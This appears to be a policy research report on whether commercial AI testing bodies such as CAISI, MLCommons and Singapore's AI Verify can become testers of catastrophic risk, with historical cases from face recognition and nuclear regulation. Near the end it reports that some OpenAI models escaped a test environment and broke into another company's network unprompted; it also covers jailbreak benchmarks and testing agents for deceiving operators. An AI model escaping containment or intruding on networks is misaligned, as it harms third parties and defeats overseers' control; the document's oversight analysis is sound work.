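Senator Maria Cantwell's change of position is perhaps the best sign that a voluntary body can gain stronger powers. Cantwell co-sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. In October she released a framework in which NIST would set safety standards for the most advanced models, and the government and outside groups would test those models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that penalties could be civil or criminal,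 though the framework has no bill text and leaves enforcement for later discussion.

NIST's existing role probably made it easier to choose as the body to set standards. But the proposal came after months of rising concern about AI safety, so it is only weak evidence that commercial measurement creates demand for legal power. A committee aide suggested that tests related to biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers could examine whether agents deceive their operators. NIST could therefore set the standards while other organizations do much of the testing.

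Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that a frightening incident could create sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. If he is right, having an institution ready would save time, as in the middle version of the argument, but Congress would still have to pass a law.

### The European Union wrote separate rules for advanced models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines product law with rules for advanced AI models. Under the product rules, developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before sale. Many can do the assessment themselves, but some products, including certain medical devices, need approval from an independent certification body.

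The Act has different rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model's programming interface or source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine for offenses, including refusing access, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

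These powers came from separate rules for general-purpose models, added during the Act's negotiation, rather than from conformity assessment. The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, was largely a product law and had no such rules. In December 2022, member state governments suggested extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, which would have been a clearer case of product regulation expanding to cover them. The European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for foundation models in June 2023, and the final Act gave general-purpose models their own chapter.

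Product law still helped, because lawmakers could add the new rules to a bill already under negotiation and borrow familiar remedies such as recalls. The bodies that certify products helped much less. The Commission gave enforcement to a new AI Office instead, and in 2025 it sought outside contractors to help assess risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The product rules fell behind, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements because the standards were not ready. Independent experts had already written a code of practice for general-purpose models in less than a year.

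Even the EU has limited powers before a model's release. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which could be before release. But the Commission's clearest power to evaluate the model begins when the developer offers it in the EU.

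The European timetable suggests that 24 months may be optimistic for legal access. Almost 38 months passed between Parliament's proposal for separate duties and the start of enforcement. If the illustrative calculation used 38 months instead, legal access would be the slowest job with or without a commercial program, so the program would save no time.

By contrast, Congress passed the building-collapse law less than 13 months after the September 11 attacks. If legal access took 13 months and the government could hire staff only once the institution existed, a commercial program would cut the total wait from 33 months to 13. So commercial measurement is most useful as preparation when legislators move quickly. But Congress moved quickly in this case only after thousands of people had died, and premise 4 requires governments to be ready before the harm.

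## Have bodies built for commercial purposes later tested for serious harms?

After September 11, 2001, Congress gave NIST's building scientists the new job of investigating serious collapses. Under the argument for commercial measurement, a body that began by comparing AI products would similarly go on to test for mass harm. Four earlier cases help show how realistic this is: NIST's face recognition tests, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI testing program.

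### How institutions take on new purposes

Political scientists use the term institutional conversion for redirecting an existing body to new ends. In *Comment les institutions évoluent* (2013), the French translation of a 2003 essay, Thelen criticizes the view that institutions stay much the same until an outside shock destroys them. Many survive and change, and they can end up serving purposes far from those of their founders. For example, the US Supreme Court mostly handled federalism and commercial disputes in the 19th century, but became an important forum for minority rights and individual liberties in the 20th.

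In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen offered a typology of such changes. Mahoney and Thelen later used it in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* to distinguish four types. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Type of change | What happens | What it could look like in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Congress closes a benchmark program and creates a risk-testing agency |
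| Layering | New rules join the old ones | Congress lets a benchmark program demand unreleased models |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes with the world around them | A voluntary program covers less of the risk as developers keep their best models private |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people use them in new ways | Staff with a general duty to study AI reliability start testing for help with weapons |

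By these definitions, the building-collapse law was layering, because Congress added new powers to NIST's existing ones.

Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion when defenders of the existing arrangement have few ways to block a change and the people who interpret or enforce the rules have a lot of discretion. If the defenders are strong and the rules are strict, reformers usually have to settle for layering.

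The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission shows that discretion can achieve a lot, even at an agency that Congress more or less deliberately made weak when creating it in 1964. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. According to Mahoney and Thelen, this produced one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world. But the commission's officials started with a statute that applied to employers, whereas NIST's statutes give it no power over AI developers that a court could expand.

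Conversion can also work against a body's original purpose. In 1981, a Socialist government in France passed laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in those laws to set up company-based forms of representation that competed with the unions. Mahoney and Thelen call people who make this kind of change "opportunists", because they use whatever possibilities an institution offers without a settled view on whether to keep it. A measurement body with a flexible mandate could likewise test for risks under one government and be used to promote AI sales under the next.

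Giovanni Capoccia, another political scientist, adds that existing institutions can help the people in charge channel, delay or prevent change. In voluntary AI testing, NIST has wide discretion over what to measure, and few people can stop it from reanalyzing data it already holds. But a developer can block any test that requires its unreleased model. The theory suggests that a measurement body could often convert its existing tests on its own, but would need a new law or an unusually cooperative industry to get access to models.

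### Face recognition and demographic errors

The Face Recognition Vendor Test began in 2000, when face recognition had recently moved from research laboratories to the commercial market. Government agencies kept asking how good the technology was. According to *FRVT 2000 Evaluation Report* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2000), the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office, its research agency DARPA and the National Institute of Justice sponsored a test of products on sale. Companies had to compare 13,872 images with one another, making more than 192 million comparisons. NIST designed the test and two Navy centers ran it, according to *FRVT 2000*, an archived page about the test.

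The test was therefore commercial in what it measured, but many of the expected customers were police forces and security agencies. These agencies later supplied the photographs that made it possible to study demographic errors. A program that served only retailers or phone makers might not have had those photographs.

A larger round followed in 2002, in response to the USA PATRIOT Act and the Enhanced Border Security Act, according to NIST. Ten companies took part, and the main test used 121,589 images of 37,437 people from a State Department visa archive. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes this round as the first to examine demographics. The leading systems identified an average of 62% of people aged 18 to 22, compared with 74% of those aged 38 to 42. They also generally did better on men than on women. The 2002 summary has no results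 by race.

In December 2019, NIST published its main study of face recognition errors by demographic group, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The study tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and photographs of travelers at the border.

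The tests measured two kinds of error. In a false positive, an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, and in a false negative, it fails to match two photographs of the same person. False negative rates usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans, though some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

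These differences matter because most systems apply the same threshold to everyone. Suppose an agency sets its threshold so that one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match for one group. If another group's rate is 100 times higher, its members get a false match in one comparison in 1,000. A false match at a border might let an impostor through, and one in a police search might lead to a false accusation.

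The new study reused nearly everything from NIST's existing tests. Romine (2020), who directed the NIST laboratory that ran the tests, told a House committee in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* that developers anywhere were already submitting algorithms through a free, continuous program. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI provided the images. Many came with the person's age, sex, and race or country of birth, so NIST could calculate the usual error rates separately for each group.

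The motivation for the 2019 study came from outside NIST. Grother and colleagues cite a Georgetown University report on police use of face recognition, and research showing that some systems classified the gender of black women poorly. That research was about a different task, so NIST looked for similar problems in face recognition. NIST does not seem to have needed a new law to do this. The study came seventeen years after NIST tested age and sex effects in 2002, but for much of that time NIST wasn't working on a large study of race. It began regular reports on demographic effects, with smaller sets of photographs, in 2017. Two years is therefore a fairer estimate of how long it took to expand the work, although it leaves out the many years NIST had spent building the program.

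Grother and colleagues did not study how people reviewed the computer's suggestions or try to explain why the errors differed. They also left out images from the internet and video surveillance. The algorithms were prototypes, so an agency would still have to test its own system with its own photographs.

NIST also had no power to act on the findings. ExecutiveGov's *House Panel Asks DHS to Shed Light on Face Recognition Techs Accuracy* reports that the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee asked DHS to assess whether it should stop using such algorithms. McLaughlin and Castro (2020), in *The Critics Were Wrong*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data, emphasizing that the best algorithms were highly accurate and differed very little between groups. Both responses had some basis in the results, because several developers had submitted search algorithms with no detectable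 difference in false positives. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics.

This is good evidence that a commercial testing program can uncover a serious harm. But an unequal error rate means that a product is failing to do what its maker intended, and accuracy tests are designed to find such failures, whereas helping someone develop a weapon is a harm that occurs when the model works well.

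### The Atomic Energy Commission

Of the four cases, only the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) involved a catastrophic hazard. Congress created it in 1946 mainly to control nuclear technology and develop weapons. In 1954, a second law also made it responsible for promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC is therefore a poor example of a commercial body that later turned to safety, but a more useful example of what happens when one agency both promotes an industry and protects the public from it.

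The commission had all four assets in the argument for commercial measurement. It was an established institution with expert staff, national laboratories and experimental reactors. It also had legal authority that CAISI lacks, because a company needed one license to build a reactor and another to run it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written at the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, nevertheless concludes that the commission's duties were incompatible. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The following year the AEC approved construction of an advanced reactor on Lake Erie despite its own safety advisers' reservations.

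The dispute over emergency cooling shows how this affected testing. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the core continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to replace it quickly or the core may melt. In small reactors, engineers trusted the surrounding containment building to hold the radioactive material even after a meltdown. By the late 1960s, companies were planning much larger reactors. An AEC task force reported in 1967 that if the emergency cooling failed, a meltdown might breach the containment. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system.

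Engineers had little experimental evidence that it would work. The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to build a reactor in Idaho, called LOFT, to study the loss of cooling water. Weak management, a design change and reduced funding repeatedly delayed the project. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC also moved money from LOFT and other safety research to fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use and were then a national priority. The AEC's regulatory staff and safety advisers objected.

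In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran smaller experiments to help design LOFT. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The experiments cast doubt on the calculations engineers were using to show that real systems would work. They didn't prove that those systems would fail, since the simulated core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the layout was quite different.

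The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was under pressure to license reactors faster, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder program. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria before its task force had finished studying the problem. The criteria limited the heat that reactors could generate, which forced some to run at lower power.

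Critics were not satisfied, and the AEC held a public hearing from January 1972 to July 1973. Participants included the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities, and a coalition of about 60 citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the critics, complained that the hearing board was made up of AEC employees. In December 1973 the AEC adopted permanent requirements stricter than the interim ones. The AEC already had the legal authority to write these rules, but it took nearly three years after the failed experiments to settle them.

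Legal authority over one hazard didn't give the AEC power over others. In the late 1960s, critics wanted it to stop nuclear plants from discharging hot water that could harm fish. The AEC replied that its statute covered only radiation, and the Justice Department and federal courts agreed. The AEC also opposed bills to give it this power unless they applied to coal and oil plants too, because it feared putting nuclear power at a disadvantage. Authority over product quality may likewise be hard to extend to catastrophic risk, because the law may not cover the new hazard and the agency may not want the extra power.

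By 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had lost so much credibility that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its duties, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and their licensing powers. The Energy Research and Development Administration received the AEC's extensive technical staff and national laboratories, according to *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a committee report on the bill.

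The split took effect only 100 days after Ford signed the law. This supports the middle version of the argument, in which existing assets shorten the delay before credible testing begins. However, Congress was mainly transferring people who already regulated reactors under existing law, and they had not learned to do so through the promotional work. The new regulator also lost direct control of the laboratories and had to build a research program that relied partly on contracts with them.

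Even after the split, researchers concentrated on large pipe breaks, because these seemed to be the worst case, and paid much less attention to small leaks and confused operators. LOFT did not run its first loss-of-cooling test with a nuclear core until December 1978. Less than four months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

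### MLCommons moves from speed to hazards

MLCommons is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, chip makers and universities. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed benchmarks that engineers from companies and universities started in 2018. An MLPerf training test measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a target level of quality. The results serve a commercial purpose, since chip makers use them in advertising and buyers use them to compare hardware.

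In October 2023, as chatbots were spreading quickly, MLCommons set up a working group on AI safety. It released a trial benchmark in April 2024 and the first full version, AILuminate, in December 2024. This took about 14 months and needed no new law. MLPerf's software was of little use, since timing a computer has almost nothing in common with judging a chatbot's answers. MLCommons mainly reused its ability to get competitors to agree on a test and publish the results. It also had help from Stanford researchers who had already built a broad benchmark for language models.

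AILuminate covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, privacy and "indiscriminate weapons". The tested system answers 12,000 hidden prompts, and a group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules for that hazard. MLCommons converts the share of unacceptable answers into one of five grades, from poor to excellent. A system is graded excellent if less than 0.1% of its answers are unacceptable. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system.

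The weapons category includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with powerful explosives. It tests whether a chatbot's answers would help or encourage someone to make or use them. A company that wants to put a chatbot on its website can use the results to see how often the chatbot responds badly to a fairly direct request.

A dangerous-capability test would have to do much more than AILuminate, which does not check whether a recipe would work or whether it would give a novice any information that an internet search would not. The first version used single prompts, so it could not show what a user might learn over weeks of conversation. It did not give the model laboratory software or other tools. A risk tester would normally try to disable the model's safeguards, but the AILuminate testers did not, because the safeguards were part of what they wanted to measure.

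The first results show that the grade is a poor guide to capability. Google's small Gemma 2 9B received "very good", one grade above OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o. OLMo, a small research model from the Allen Institute for AI, received "poor". It gave unacceptable answers more often than GPT-4o, but almost certainly had less knowledge of weapons. A developer could even improve a model's grade while making it more dangerous, by making it refuse more often while also greatly increasing its knowledge of biology. Anyone who got past the refusals would then have access to a more capable model.

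Because an excellent grade is based on an average, a system that earns one can still give an unacceptable answer to a persistent user. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent requests would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Most of these answers might be useless, but the test does not measure how many are.

In October 2025, MLCommons published a trial benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Safety scores for text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average under attack. The benchmark brought MLCommons closer to risk testing because it studied determined misuse as well as ordinary requests, but it still measured only whether the safeguards held, not how much harm a model could enable without them.

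### Singapore's toolkit and its safety institute

Singapore's media and communications regulator and its data protection commission launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI products, as a pilot in May 2022. A bank could use it to check whether a loan-approval system treated groups fairly, gave consistent results and could explain its decisions. The toolkit combined software tests with questions about how the company managed the system. It was voluntary and was meant to help companies show customers that their products were trustworthy. The first version could not test generative AI.

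Singapore made the toolkit open source in June 2023 and set up the AI Verify Foundation, whose leading members included Google, IBM and Microsoft. In May 2024 the foundation released Moonshot, a separate toolkit for testing language models. It also began working on shared safety benchmarks with MLCommons, another commercial testing project that had taken up similar problems at about the same time.

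Singapore named its AI safety institute in the same month, but the institute did not develop from AI Verify, the commercial program. The government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it had set up in June 2022 with S$50 million to research technologies for privacy and trust. The reasons were largely diplomatic, as Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes in November 2023 and governments were preparing to form an international network.

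Reusing the center saved time because it already had researchers, money and links to the government. This was a real conversion, although of a research center rather than a product-testing body. AI Verify probably helped too, by giving officials experience of AI testing and useful contacts in industry. How much it helped is unclear, because Singapore might have created an institute anyway.

The institute's early work was close to commercial measurement. In November 2024 it joined its British and American counterparts in testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. In 2025 it worked on a joint test of AI agents, in which Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and UK AISI led the part on cyberattacks. This division was sensible, but it suggests that Singapore's background in trustworthy products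 had better prepared it for the failures that businesses worry about. Naming the institute also gave it no legal power to obtain an unreleased model.

### A new harm is easier to measure than a catastrophe

| | Face recognition tests | Atomic Energy Commission | MLCommons | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Comparing products, largely for government buyers | Weapons; later also promoting and regulating nuclear power | Comparing the speed of AI hardware | AI Verify: helping firms test products |
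| Assets reused | Staff, software, photographs, submitted algorithms | Regulatory staff and licensing powers | Members and ways of agreeing on tests | Staff and funding of a separate research center |
| Trigger | Outside research on bias | Lost confidence in the AEC's safety work | Spread of chatbots | International AI safety summits |
| New law | None apparent | Yes | No | No |
| Time | About 2 years from regular reports to the main study | About 20 years from the 1954 Act to the split | 14 months | 2 years from the center's launch |
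| Type of change | Conversion | Displacement | Layering | Conversion of the research center |
| What the tests missed | Causes, surveillance images, human reviewers | Small leaks and operator error | Whether dangerous advice would work | AI Verify at first excluded generative AI |

The face recognition tests and AILuminate best support premise 3, that enough of each asset carries over. In both cases, people with experience of commercial testing found a way to measure a new harm fairly quickly, without having to wait for a disaster or a new law. A government that wanted to know whether AI hiring software discriminates, or whether chatbots encourage self-harm, could reasonably expect an existing measurement program to help.

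In these successful cases, testers had three advantages that they would lack when testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They could see the harm in the system's ordinary output, as a wrong match or an unacceptable answer. They could publish most of the results without helping anyone cause harm. Developers also had a reason to take part, because they wanted to sell their systems.

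The nuclear case had more of what catastrophic-risk testing needs, including compulsory licensing and laboratories that could run dangerous experiments. But these resources came from a government program that had dealt with nuclear hazards from the start. Commercial promotion came later and made the tests slower and less open. Other agencies with two jobs may not behave this way, since NIST, for example, does not promote AI as directly as the AEC promoted reactors. Still, the case shows that such resources are not enough if the people who control them have strong reasons to avoid a bad result.

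None of the four cases shows a commercial measurement program becoming a credible tester of catastrophic risk. They support the weak version of the argument, because commercial programs left behind useful staff, data and working relationships. They only partly support the middle version, because the programs that changed quickly did not need access to anything developers wanted to withhold, and getting that access could be the step that takes longest in AI. The strong version gets almost no support, since it would require a commercial program to have replaced direct work on the hazard.

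### The bodies that never changed

Four cases cannot show how often bodies built for commercial purposes go on to test for serious harms, especially when the cases are well known. A body that takes on a new role attracts reports, hearings and historians, while one that measures the same thing for 30 years gets very little attention. If that second body closes, there may be hardly any record of whether it could have taken on a new role.

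Searching for commercial measurement bodies that later tested for serious harms can make them seem more common than they are. Suppose that 5 of 50 such bodies later test for a serious harm, a rate of 10%. A researcher who looks for examples finds 4 of those 5, but only 2 of the 45 that don't. The rate among the bodies the researcher found is 4 of 6, or 67%.

NIST's Text Retrieval Conference shows that a measurement program can last for decades and produce useful results without moving far from its original purpose. It has compared systems for finding documents since 1992. For a few years from 2019, it included tests on misleading health information, another example of old methods being applied to a new harm. But its main work is still measuring how well systems find information. Nobody asked it to become a center for testing catastrophic risk, and it has not become one.

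Relying on famous cases makes successful conversions look too common compared with no change, but it may also make agencies that both promote and test an industry look worse than they usually are. Historians have written about the AEC partly because its two jobs conflicted so publicly. An agency that did both competently would have produced fewer angry hearings and might be just as hard to find as one that never changed.

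A fairer study would list every measurement program running in a given year, such as 2000, and follow each one. It would record whether anyone asked the program to test for a serious harm, how long the change took, and whether a body without a commercial program did the same job sooner. The last comparison would help show how much is lost when premise 5 fails and the money would otherwise have gone to risk testing.

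## What happened in the United States when dangerous capabilities arrived?

No commercial measurement body in the four earlier cases had to deal with AI that could cause mass harm. The United States came close to that situation in 2026. CAISI had spent most of a year under a mandate to serve commercial AI when Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of serious cyberattacks. This is the most direct test of the argument so far, but it is imperfect because CAISI began as a safety institute.

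### A year under a commercial mandate

In early June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISI kept the job of testing for national security risks, but NIST says it focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that CAISI also gained the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. At an awards ceremony a week earlier, Lutnick had said people wanted somewhere to learn whether a model was safe, but added, "we're not going to regulate it."

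Some people who worried about AI risk were relieved. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

CAISI stayed small. In April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote that Congress had most recently given NIST $1.85 billion. This included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million (18%) was for CAISI. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology, also lent CAISI $10 million over two years, so Transformer estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million.

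The loan helps explain why ABC News puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director after four days. Chris Fall took over the same month. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the government had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

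CAISI nevertheless gained more access to unreleased models. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated those agreements to reflect its new mandate. Five leading American developers had now agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

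These agreements are perhaps the best evidence for the argument in this episode. A body with a commercial mandate persuaded three more companies, over which it had no legal power, to submit to tests that could produce unwelcome results. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that industry groups' first reactions were supportive, and quotes the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, calling CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work.

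But CAISI's position was already less secure than the announcement suggested. The day before, The New York Times had reported that the administration was considering an executive order on testing models before release. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section about the new agreements from its website and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation.

### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

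At first, Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of companies and organizations, which used it to look for security vulnerabilities. The same ability could help attackers, and some officials also worried that advanced models could help people develop biological weapons.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, and CISA helps protect civilian ones.

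The framework was to work in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a threshold based on the classified tests.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

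The order does not require developers to take part, and it rules out using this section to create a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or the definition of a "covered" model is too narrow. The order provided no new money, and the Service found it unclear which organizations should do the technical work.

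The order does not name CAISI. The three lead agencies had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, when designing the system, so NIST could advise on how to test models in general. But NIST is not among the offices to be consulted when the NSA's director decides whether a particular model is covered.

The 30-day period is longer than some earlier ones; UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would also suit CAISI's pace. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished a broad assessment on July 8, 22 days later. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. Its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. So CAISI could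 produce useful results on several risks in about three weeks, although testing a secret model in a classified environment would probably take longer.

The security agencies had a reasonable case for taking on the cyber work, because the NSA knows how foreign governments attack computers and much of that knowledge is classified. CAISI's mandate was to lead unclassified tests. But the May agreements already allowed classified testing, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

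### The halt to public reports

The same Wall Street Journal report, from June 9, said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. It named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt directly and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

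Later publications complicate this account. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI later that month. Both models are Chinese, so these reports don't show whether CAISI was free to publish bad news about an American one. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had also stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had asked CAISI to study this subject and publish evaluations as appropriate.

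CAISI kept publishing methods but published fewer results on individual models. In November it released its draft guidance on uplift studies, and NIST's news page also lists a document on handling incidents during AI training and testing. ABC News said the same month that the center had stopped publishing its research, which was too broad.

Both Republicans and Democrats objected to the halt. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and work alongside the NSA. He argued that CAISI's public findings helped American researchers and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His reasons for protecting a body that also tests for serious risks were mostly commercial, much as we would expect from premise 1.

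The dispute also shows that buyers' need for published results can conflict with the secrecy that risk testing requires. An agency that tests for both buyers and risk has to decide what to release, and the security agencies may insist on secrecy for tests that would once have been public.

### Restricting a model without a testing law

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a seldom-used export control power to tell Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* called the intervention unprecedented. According to a letter from five U.S. senators (2026), the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and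 lifted the controls completely on June 30.

CAISI had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic disabled it. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

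A single government department had a test team, access to the model and a legal power, but no public rule connected a test result to a decision. According to the U.S. Senate letter, the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". How serious a jailbreak is depends on how reliably it works, how much help the model then gives, and whether users could get similar help elsewhere. CAISI could have measured all three, and perhaps it did, but nobody has published the results.

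The export controls were also a poor substitute for legal authority to test, because they could take a model away from users but did not give CAISI a right to examine one. The senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They worried that unpredictable decisions would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab had roughly doubled after the suspension.

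OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 after discussions with the administration. Transformer reports that CAISI again had only a peripheral role in the government's decisions. In July, during one of OpenAI's own tests, some of its models escaped the test environment and broke into another company's network, though no one had instructed them to.

### From the August framework to the White House

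Fall resigned on July 20, 12 days before the deadline for the new framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting director. The center had now lost two directors in about three months, and its acting director was also running an agency with a $1.85 billion appropriation.

An unnamed White House official said the lead agencies finished the framework on time, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the framework one of the administration's most substantial efforts to create a formal review process. But CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not published it by September 10. Developers' customers and researchers outside the government therefore had no official text explaining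 how the tests worked or who ran them.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Because the program is voluntary, the NSA may not get access to every model.

CAISI kept some part in the new system. In July, Transformer cited reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and in October Reuters said CAISI played a role in the framework. Neither account specified what CAISI would do, so its work could be anything from running tests for the NSA to attending meetings about them.

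The White House also became more involved in CAISI's daily work. In October, The Information reported plans to move three CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, according to a Reuters summary. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISI, which would date the change to about April, before the executive order.

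On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

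In September, Trump had also asked AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By the time of the Associated Press report, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. CAISI would have been an obvious candidate for that job, since it already had agreements with many of the companies.

### Which of the four assets did the government use?

| Asset | Did CAISI have it in June 2026? | How did the government use it? | How did it bypass CAISI? |
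|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Yes, with agreements covering five developers | CAISI tested unreleased models and briefed other agencies | Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the new cyber program |
| Expert staff | Yes, but few | Staff tested the Anthropic model and joined technical meetings | Senior political officials made the June decisions |
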